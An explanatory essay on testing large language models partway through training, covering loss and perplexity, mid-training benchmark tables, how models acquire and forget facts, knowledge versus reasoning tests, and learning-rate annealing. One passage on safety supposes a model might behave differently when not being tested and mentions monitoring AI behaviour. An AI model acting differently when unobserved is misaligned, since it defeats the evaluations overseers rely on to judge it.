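# Assessing an AI System's General Capability Before It Has Finished Learning

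## What does it mean to test a system that is still learning?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. Its developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them gradually as the network processes a very large body of text. This training takes weeks or months. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the partly trained model and test it. An interim assessment is any such test done before training ends.

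Developers and outside evaluators use such tests to judge a model's general capability, meaning its ability to do many kinds of task well, including unfamiliar ones. How much they can conclude depends heavily on how far along the model was in its training when they tested it.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly published models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made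 that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) say this is why the training is called "self-supervised".

Each round of adjustment is called a step. The largest K2-Horizon model processed about 34 million tokens per step for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. The learning rate is the size of the change that each step makes to the weights. It normally starts near zero, rises to a peak and later falls, but developers differ on when to lower it. The K2 Team kept its largest model at the peak for nearly all of pretraining and lowered the rate only in the next stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its own open models, describes lowering the rate gradually during pretraining. Lowering the rate towards the end of a run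 is known as annealing. It usually improves the model quickly, so a test just before annealing can understate the model's capability.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints largely so they can resume a run after a machine breaks down or training goes wrong. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or roughly every 8 billion tokens. It deleted most of them during the run and usually kept one in twenty for evaluation.

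During pretraining, a model normally learns from text that was collected beforehand, not by browsing the internet. The K2 Team took its web pages from stored collections such as Common Crawl and ClueWeb, then removed duplicates, sorted billions of documents by quality and shuffled them into files for training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a Swiss family of open models. The project converts the text into tokens once, in advance, and reuses the result in later runs. When website owners have asked crawlers to stay away, it applies the request to copies of the site that older crawls had already collected, which is possible only because the text is stored.

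Training and testing need not interfere with each other. A checkpoint is a file, so an evaluator can load it on other machines and question it for a week while the main run continues. The model in training uses data already on disk, so the questions don't reach it unless somebody adds them to that data. By the end of the week, the checkpoint being tested is a week out of date.

A model that has been through pretraining but not post-training is a base model. It is good at continuing a document but often poor at holding a conversation or following instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining.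 Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base version of their 32-billion-weight model and about nine on post-training. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model for which pretraining took about 235,000 of the 250,000 hours of processor time.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmarks

The cheapest measurement of a model in training comes from the prediction task itself. Take some text, look up the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. That average is the loss. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same information on another scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of this average:

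$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th correct token, in view of all the tokens before it.

Suppose a passage has three tokens to predict, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The loss is the average, about 0.77, and $e^{0.77}$ gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given the last token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.8, that token alone would have added 4.6 to the sum, twice the original total for all three.

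Developers like to measure loss on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising it. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published such figures for the company's models, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to under 2.3. That drop looks tiny compared with how much the systems differ in use, and nobody can work out the size of that difference from the formula.

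A loss figure also means little unless we know which text and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produced it. The small K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the others', so its tokenizer cuts the same page into more tokens, and its loss is averaged over a different set of predictions. Changing the text matters too. Towards the end of the first phase of pretraining, the largest K2-Horizon model had an average training loss of 0.88. The K2 Team then changed the mixture of data, and at the end of the second phase, after another 8 trillion tokens, the loss was 0.98. The later mixture contained a larger share of web text, so the higher loss does not show that the model had got worse, and the team warns that the two levels are not directly comparable.

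Loss measures how well a system predicts, but most people care about how well it performs tasks. To measure that, evaluators use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, is a large multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. GPQA Diamond is a smaller set of hard science questions written by specialists, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

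### Three questions that one score cannot settle

Someone who tests a checkpoint may want to know what the system can do now, what it will do when it is finished, or whether it is safe to continue training it. People often switch between these questions without noticing, because they tend to cite the same number when discussing all three.

Much routine testing has a more modest aim. Ciarfaglia and colleagues ran only a small core set of tests on their early checkpoints, to confirm that training was stable and that the intended abilities were appearing. They state that they were not yet trying to compare their models with others.

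The largest K2-Horizon model shows how much the questions can differ. After pretraining, the K2 Team trained it on 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected text in four stages, and tested it with the same software after each stage. The token counts below include the 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining.

| Tested after | Tokens so far | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 16.2 trillion | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
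| Stage 2 | 16.7 trillion | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Stage 3 | 16.8 trillion | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 |
| Stage 4 | 17.0 trillion | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

The GPQA score of 70.7 after stage 1 is good evidence of what that checkpoint could do on those questions. The team averaged it over 16 attempts at the set, and the main reservation is that a different way of prompting might have produced a higher score. But it was a poor forecast of later performance. The model had already seen 95 per cent of the text it would see before post-training, yet its error rate on GPQA fell by nearly half over the last 5 per cent. Comparing the scores from stages 2 and 3 would not have helped much either, because the score stayed at 78. An evaluator might reasonably have called that a ceiling, but the score rose by almost seven points in the next stage. MMLU barely moved after stage 1, so an evaluator who relied on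 it alone would have concluded that the model was almost finished by then.

The probable reason is that the four stages differed from the training before them. The K2 Team deliberately shifted the data towards long documents, reasoning and coding, and made the passages that the model reads at one time much longer. A straight line through earlier scores does not account for these changes. The table cannot separate the effect of the new text from that of the longer passages, but the forecasting problem is the same either way.

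The 70.7 is even weaker evidence about safety. A science exam has almost no bearing on whether a model would help someone break into a computer network, or would behave differently when it was not being tested. Even a well-chosen test of a dangerous skill would have the forecasting problem, because it would measure the current model, while the decision to continue training concerns the next one. If a dangerous ability had changed as the GPQA scores did, a reassuring result at stage 1 would have been out of date by stage 4.

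Testing the model also cannot settle the whole safety question. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit to staying within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a definite milestone. Developers can check the limits by measuring the model, but the milestone depends on their own abilities and instruments, so continuing to train the same checkpoint could be acceptable in one laboratory and reckless in another.

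### Why learning has no clear end

The discussion so far has assumed that the model finishes acquiring knowledge at some point. Pretraining does stop, and the K2 Team credits it with most of what a model knows, but the model continues to receive text afterward.

Developers call the stages that come next mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The amount of training varies widely. The 16-billion-weight model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) had 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 began from an earlier model and received another 7.5 trillion tokens, more than Instella's entire pretraining.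 The order also varies. Ciarfaglia and colleagues trained their model on long documents before mid-training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues did so afterwards.

Even a published model may be trained further, so tests of it can turn out to be interim assessments of its successor. The first Apertus models came out in September 2025, after training on 15 trillion tokens. To make the 2026 models, Xu and colleagues trained the smaller 2025 base model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion, adding images and sound to the text, and then put both through post-training again.

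The line between base models and post-trained ones has also blurred because some developers now use post-training material in mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training text. The K2 Team did the same with conversations and records of models using tools, and cautions that its mid-training checkpoints therefore have an unfair advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against fully post-trained ones. A score labelled "base model" may come from a system trained on many instructions or on none.

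Post-training is no longer a minor finishing step. The supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model ran to 330 billion tokens, over three times the size of Instella's mid-training, and probably included some new facts. Post-training can also continue after release. After publishing their first reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the improved result as Olmo 3.1, with the base model unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to a larger example from OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of the progress between them to post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering.

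A model with a search tool can get new information without any change to its weights. One part of K2-Horizon's post-training gave the model a search engine and rewarded it for using the engine successfully. A model with this skill can answer questions about events that happened after its last training step. Evaluators therefore have to switch search off to measure stored knowledge, and leave it on to measure what users will get. The second test is usually not possible in the middle of pretraining, because the model hasn't yet learned how to use search.

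## Can a half-trained model's general ability be told apart from what it knows?

A model halfway through pretraining may get a question about Iranian politics wrong because it hasn't stored the relevant facts yet, or because it has them and can't reason from them. The score is the same in both cases, but the difference matters because the rest of the training text may well supply missing facts, while we can't assume it will supply a missing ability. To tell the two apart, we need some idea of how facts get into a model's weights. Training stores them less reliably than the phrase "reading the internet" suggests.

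### Facts build up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) taught models facts they could not have read before. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about fictional people and events, such as a government of Mars led by a statesman called Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models, with the passages mixed into the ordinary text. Forty passages appeared ten times each in the same words, 100 steps apart. Another 40 appeared ten times but were reworded each time, and the last 40 appeared once. Each passage filled only part of one of the 2,048 sequences in a training step.

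At every step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some rephrased it, and some required combining several of its statements. Log probability is the loss without its minus sign, so higher is better.

Each exposure raised the figure almost immediately, and it then fell as training continued on other text. The gain was largest for copied sentences, smaller for rephrased ones and smallest for those that combined several statements. When a passage was repeated, part of the earlier gain remained and the new exposure added to it. Identical repetition produced bigger jumps than varied wording but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two groups of passages were at similar levels.

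The forgetting followed a regular curve. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the peak gain that is left $t$ steps after the peak. Then, with logarithms to base 10,

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For the model with seven billion weights, $a$ came out between 0.14 and 0.26. If it is 0.25, the model loses half of the peak gain between the 10th and the 1,000th step, and only another quarter by the 10,000th. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although what they fitted is a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps.)

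The line eventually reaches zero, when the whole gain has been lost. For the seven-billion-weight model, that happens between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the peak, depending on the checkpoint and the kind of test sentence. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that this creates a "learnability threshold". If a fact recurs at longer intervals than this, each gain vanishes before the next one arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. The hypothesis needs caution because they followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and extended the line at least tenfold. They also measured only probabilities, and did not check whether the model would produce the fact when asked.

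More training did not make the models learn facts faster. The researchers tested checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the gain from each exposure to a fact was no larger in the later ones. The seven-billion-weight model did gain more per exposure than the one-billion-weight model. If more training generally leaves the gain per exposure no larger, later checkpoints do better on factual tests mainly because their training has included more facts, more often.

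### A flat score can come just before recall

The gradual build-up in OLMo took place in models that had already learned how to retrieve facts. It may be different earlier in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and a program wrote the sentences from templates. One attribute did not predict another, so a correct completion had to come from stored knowledge. To rule out word-for-word memory, the researchers tested the model on each person using sentence forms it had not seen for that person. Their standard model had 44 million weights, about 1/700 as many as the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.

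The models went through three phases. In the first, they quickly learned which attributes were common, but not whose they were. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 200 cities, each a single token, the lowest loss a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals would be ln 200, or about 5.3. In the second phase, the loss stayed at this no-knowledge level for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to match people with their attributes only in the third phase.

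During the plateau, the model was learning to direct its attention towards the person's name, which it needed in order to look anything up. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next prediction. The researchers checked this by saving one model's attention patterns at several moments and imposing them on a new model as it trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau. An evaluator who tested recall in the second phase would have found almost no correct answers and no upward trend, shortly before the model started to learn the facts in earnest.

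When some people appeared in the data far more often than others, the models built the lookup mechanism sooner but then learned the rarely mentioned people more slowly. Internet text is also very uneven, so its famous people and places may likewise help models build the mechanism sooner. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that similar plateaus occur in ordinary pretraining, each tied to a particular task, but they showed this only for their artificial task.

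When their models began to recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. Their confidence was lower on average for the absent people. But many more people are still new to a half-trained model than to a finished one, so a fluent answer about an obscure scientist is poor evidence that the model has reached the text about her.

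### Rare facts arrive late or never

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used real text, though still on a small scale. They trained 12 models of up to one billion weights on the English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens). Before training, they used software to label the mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. This let them look up which training steps had included a subject together with a particular fact about it. They tested their largest model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure.

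The models scored about 66 per cent on questions whose subject and answer often occur together in Wikipedia, but only 7.4 per cent on the whole set, which mostly concerns obscure facts. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on the rest.

However, the model also forgot some frequent facts after learning them. Between one test and the next, it both gained and lost facts, and both changes were more common among the frequent ones. It forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts that had appeared over 1,000 times, and learned 8 per cent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Timing also varied by subject. The model learned most about which country things belong to in the last 20,000 steps, but most about people's religions in the 20,000 steps before. Across all subjects, it learned the largest share of facts in the final interval, although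 the learning rate was then at its lowest. A test at the halfway point would have come before much of this learning, and before more of it in some subjects than in others.

Even if a model forgets nothing, chance makes its coverage of facts uneven. If a fact is expected to appear four times in a full training run, at random moments, we expect two appearances by the halfway point. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes such random counts, the probability of no appearance is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of appearances. That is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent, at the halfway point and $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent, at the end.

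One appearance of a fact is probably not enough for a model to learn it, judging by the small gains that Chang and colleagues measured. The table uses the purely illustrative assumption that a model can recall a fact once the fact has appeared three times.

| Expected appearances in full run | Not yet met at halfway | Not met by the end | Recalled at halfway | Recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
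| 1 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | practically 0 | 99.7% | practically 100% |

An early test barely understates recall of the common facts in the bottom row. Facts in the top row are so rare that even the finished model recalls few of them. Recall changes most in the middle, rising from a third to three quarters in the second half of the run. An interim test therefore most understates knowledge of rare facts, except those so rare that the model never learns them. Recall would grow much more on questions about minor composers than on questions about capital cities.

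A model is less likely to learn such facts than the table suggests, because it forgets between appearances. In a run as long as that of the largest K2-Horizon model, four appearances would be nearly 4 trillion tokens apart on average, well past the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated for OLMo. That estimate does not carry over directly, because they found that models forget more slowly when each step covers more text. With steps a sixteenth of the normal size, the threshold fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. The K2 Team's steps were about eight times as large as OLMo's, which should raise the threshold, but nobody has measured by how much.

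### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

If a score from the middle of training understates knowledge so unevenly, a measure of ability that depends on knowledge as little as possible would help. Psychologists have wanted the same thing for people. In his 1971 theory, Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up by learning. Puzzles made of abstract shapes mostly measure the first, and vocabulary tests mostly measure the second.

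Cattell's distinction is still part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests are based. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers: a general factor at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning and "comprehension-knowledge", the current name for crystallised intelligence.

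In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, applied the distinction to machines. He argues that skill at a task cannot by itself show intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and would probably learn other things well too. A chess program may play well using methods that are useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems reach the same skill over the same range of tasks, the more intelligent is the one that needed less experience and less built-in knowledge. His measure also gives more weight to tasks that differ more from what the system has already encountered.

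By this standard, a rise in a checkpoint's scores is not in itself a rise in intelligence, since the model has also had more experience. Taken literally, the definition even rates a half-trained model above the finished one when they score the same on a test, because the half-trained model has seen only half the text. Separating two kinds of learning resolves this puzzle. The first is training, which turns text into weights. The second happens when the model works out a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Evaluators who ask about a checkpoint's ability usually mean the second kind.

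Evidence is mixed on whether the first kind improves during training. Chang and colleagues found no improvement in how much OLMo gained from each exposure to a new fact. In one experiment, Zucchet and colleagues kept replacing the people in their training biographies, and they report that the model learned new people more easily as training went on. Both results are about storing facts, so they are weak evidence about learning a skill.

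*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet's definition written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. The objection is fair for a practical evaluator, because a model that learns slowly but already does most tasks well may be more useful, and more dangerous, than a quick learner that does few of them.

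A second approach includes knowledge in the definition of general intelligence but scores it separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10 per cent of the total. One is general knowledge. Another is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that a system cannot solve from learned habits alone. The rest include mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories.

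Their results for two OpenAI models show why separate scores are useful. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. General knowledge rose only from 8 points out of 10 to 9, while on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10. An evaluator who had tested only knowledge would have missed most of the progress. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because graders award whole points by judgement and GPT-4's 8 for knowledge left little room to rise.

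The total is less informative than the profile of ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as a plain average, so a strong score for knowledge can make up for a weak one for reasoning. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent for speed gets nine points towards general intelligence even if it cannot retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this and recommend publishing all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their framework measures how many areas a system covers but does not require it to transfer its abilities to new conditions, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

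### Tests that need little knowledge

One way to take knowledge out of a test is to put the facts in the prompt. The evaluator asks a question twice, once alone and once with a passage containing everything needed to answer it. If the model fails without the passage and succeeds with it, it probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't retrieve it. If it fails both times, the problem is in its reading or reasoning, or in the form of the question. Base models may not treat a question as something to answer, so Gottesman and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence whose next words are the answer.

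Unfortunately, a model may answer from the facts in its weights instead of those in the prompt, and Gottesman and colleagues found that how often it does so changes during training. They gave checkpoints a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by the start of the same sentence, and recorded how often the model completed it in line with the prompt. After 10,000 steps, it did so in 58 to 78 per cent of cases. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it followed the prompt much less often when the statement contradicted a fact it had met often in training. For rarely mentioned facts, the figure fell, partly recovered and fell again.

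An early checkpoint can beat its finished successor on this kind of test simply because it has less stored knowledge to interfere with its answers. If the prompt contains true facts instead, the later model may answer from memory without using the passage. Passages about invented subjects avoid both problems. Chang and colleagues wrote about fictional Martian politics to study how facts enter a model's weights, but similar passages would also work for a reading test, since no checkpoint would have stored knowledge of the subject.

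Evaluators can invent the rules as well as the facts. For example, they might tell a system that in a made-up language *tam* means "one fox", *tamosh* means "several foxes" and *brel* means "one boat", then ask it for "several boats". The system's earlier reading doesn't directly supply the answer, *brelosh*. Hendrycks and colleagues include the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the person or system must sort cards by an unstated rule, with only feedback on which attempts were right to go on.

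The third method is to use puzzles whose content is familiar but does not matter, so that a solver who had never heard of the places mentioned could still find the answer. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a traveller has 14 days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other cities, but not Bucharest with Reykjavik. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has to come second because it is the only city with direct flights to both of the others, and the meeting puts Bucharest last. The stays add up to 16 days, but each of the two flight days counts for both cities, so the trip fits into 14. She is therefore in Reykjavik from day 1 to 7, in London from day 7 to 10 and in Bucharest from day 10 to 14.

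In Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic notions that he considers close to innate in people, so that success would not depend on schooling.

Tests of general ability can easily end up depending on knowledge too. One of the memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* gives the list "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and asks for the nonsense words in alphabetical order, which requires knowing that "chair" is a real word. Another task describes a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know that they are mouldy. This question tests reasoning about what another person can know, but a model may get it wrong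 only because it has not learned that the cans are sealed and opaque. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that questions about other people's beliefs also draw on general knowledge.

Practice is harder to deal with. If a developer generates a million grid puzzles and trains a model on them, such puzzles then test the model's crystallised skill rather than its fluid ability, though they look the same as before. Rewording questions or writing new ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, detects a model that has memorised particular answers but not one that has practised the whole type of question. The problem is worse for interim assessment because the training text changes. A puzzle that was new to a model in pretraining may be routine a few weeks later, once mid-training has introduced worked reasoning.

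### Reasoning comes from the same text

A more basic objection to the whole idea is that a language model has no separate source for its reasoning. Its initial weights contain neither facts nor methods, and it learns both by predicting the next token of the same documents. When it adds *-osh* to *brel*, it is presumably using what it learned from thousands of pages about real languages and their plurals. On this view, "fluid" ability in a model is more abstract crystallised knowledge, and a test designed to exclude knowledge excludes only the kinds that are easy to name.

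I think the objection is right about where the ability comes from, but that does not make the distinction useless. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) separates knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much the model must do with information after recalling it, regardless of where either ability came from. Retrieval requires little further work, while reasoning requires the model to combine or transform the information through intermediate steps. Most tasks need both, so the paper places them along a continuum. A method learned from text also applies to cases the text never mentions, which is not true of a composer's date of birth. The remaining half of pretraining therefore affects general ability and knowledge differently, even though they have a common origin.

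The other part of the objection is statistical. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. If all capabilities rise together, separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may measure the same thing. Human test scores are also correlated, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a general factor at the top, and the correlation has several possible explanations. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether the pattern they found indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning accumulated learning.

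A correlation between abilities across models may not hold within a single training run. Height and vocabulary rise together in a group of children aged four to fourteen, but a child's height is a bad guide to which words she will learn next year. Similarly, large models may beat small ones at everything even though knowledge and reasoning grow at different times within each model. On-the-spot reasoning improved far more than general knowledge between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and competition mathematics scores improved far more than MMLU scores during K2-Horizon's mid-training. Neither comparison is clean, because the knowledge scores were already near their maximum and the training methods had changed, but they show that knowledge and reasoning need not improve together.

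Zucchet and colleagues found better evidence of a real separation inside the small models they trained. When they trained a finished model further on a new set of people, its knowledge of the old set collapsed within a few hundred steps, but the attention patterns it used to look people up barely changed. They trace the damage to a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers, where the facts seem to be stored. Looking up a person's employer is one simple skill in a 44-million-weight model, and it is very different from planning a journey. Still, the result shows that a model can keep a skill while losing much of the knowledge that the skill works on, even when it learned both from the same sentences.

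Evaluators would most like a study that follows both kinds of task through the checkpoints of a single large training run. The closest is *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks through the training of six open models. To sort the questions, Su and colleagues used eight other models, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024. They classed a question as stable if the probability of the question and its answer was similar across all eight models, and as variable if it differed a lot from year to year.

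In the earliest checkpoints, the models did about equally well on the two groups of items. By the end of training, they did better on the variable items in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. After an adjustment for difficulty, the gap was 6.9 points on MMLU and two sets of school science questions, but only half a point on three benchmarks of everyday common sense. So on the tests that depend most on knowledge, the average score hid a gap between the two groups that opened during training.

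It is less clear how far this helps distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Su and colleagues sorted the questions by how much their probability varied between years, which is not the same as their rarity or the amount of reasoning they require. A stricter adjustment for difficulty cut the overall gap to 1.4 points. The more variable questions improved faster later in training, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers averaged the results within each of the four model families (p = 0.13). Each model also had only one training run.

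Whether a checkpoint "knows" a fact may depend on the format of the test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows individual facts through 105 OLMo checkpoints, 100 of them from pretraining, to test whether a fact becomes usable in sentence completion, multiple choice and other formats at the same time. When it doesn't, a closed-book test in one format will miss some facts that the checkpoint can use in another.

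An evaluator could test the separation directly and inexpensively, since OLMo's checkpoints are public. Each checkpoint would be given a set of obscure factual questions, the same questions with invented facts supplied, and a set of puzzles with invented rules. If puzzle scores levelled off while factual recall was still climbing, a half-trained model's ability would be a fair guide to the finished model's, at least until mid-training changed the data. If puzzle scores were still climbing at the end of pretraining, the halfway score would understate the finished model's ability as well as its knowledge, and removing facts from the test would solve only part of the problem.

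## Why can a single checkpoint give the wrong score?

A single checkpoint's score can mislead even if the test is good. A model still training at a high learning rate does worse than it would if its developer lowered the rate to finish training at that point, so its score is biased downwards. Scores also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints without any lasting change in what the model can do, and the choice of questions adds further error. Using more questions and checkpoints reduces the random errors but not the bias.

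When people ask how good a system is so far, they usually mean the model that the developer could have after a short wind-down. An unannealed checkpoint's score is wrong for that model, although it is accurate for the checkpoint tested.

### How annealing improves a model

The direction of each training step comes from a single batch of text. A batch is a small sample, so the direction is partly useful and partly an accident of which documents were in it. At a high learning rate, both parts move the weights a long way, and the weights repeatedly overshoot good values and come back. As the learning rate falls, the accidental moves shrink, and the weights settle close to those values.

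A toy model with one weight, $x$, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let its loss be $x^2/2$, so that the best value is zero, and suppose that each step follows the true slope plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the weight never comes to rest. It keeps jittering around zero, which adds to the average loss:

$$\text{excess loss} = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

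Cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 removes about nine tenths of this excess. But using the low rate from the start would make training much slower. A weight far from zero takes about 7 steps to halve its distance at the higher rate and about 69 at the lower one. Developers therefore start with a high rate and lower it later.

For a real network, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare the loss to a slide. The model travels down the length of the slide while swinging from one side wall to the other. Further training takes it down the slide, and annealing calms the swinging, so the model drops from the walls to the floor. They turn the picture into a formula for the held-out loss at any step $s$:

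$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i \qquad\qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

$L_0$ is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training at a constant learning rate. $S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which is roughly how far the weights have moved. $A$ and $\alpha$ control how fast the loss falls with that distance. Because the exponent is negative, each further unit of distance lowers the loss by less.

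$S_2$ measures the annealing so far, and $C$ converts it into a reduction in loss. The difference $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$ is the cut in the learning rate at step $k$, and it is negative if the rate goes up. The constant $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 (Tissue and colleagues used 0.999), so a cut adds its full size to $S_2$ immediately, 99.9 per cent of it at the next step, and a little less at each step after that. They included $\lambda$ because the loss continued its earlier trend for a while after they reversed the direction of the learning rate.

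They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps with a model of 594 million weights, one at a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and one that decreased gradually. The result was $L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$. It then predicted the losses of 60,000-step runs on other schedules with an average error of about 0.2 per cent. Putting numbers into it shows what a test of an unannealed checkpoint would miss:

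| Checkpoint | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 16,000, constant rate | 3.2 | 0 | 2.854 |
| Step 20,000, constant rate | 4.0 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Step 20,000, rate lowered to zero over the last 4,000 steps | 3.6 | 0.151 | 2.778 |

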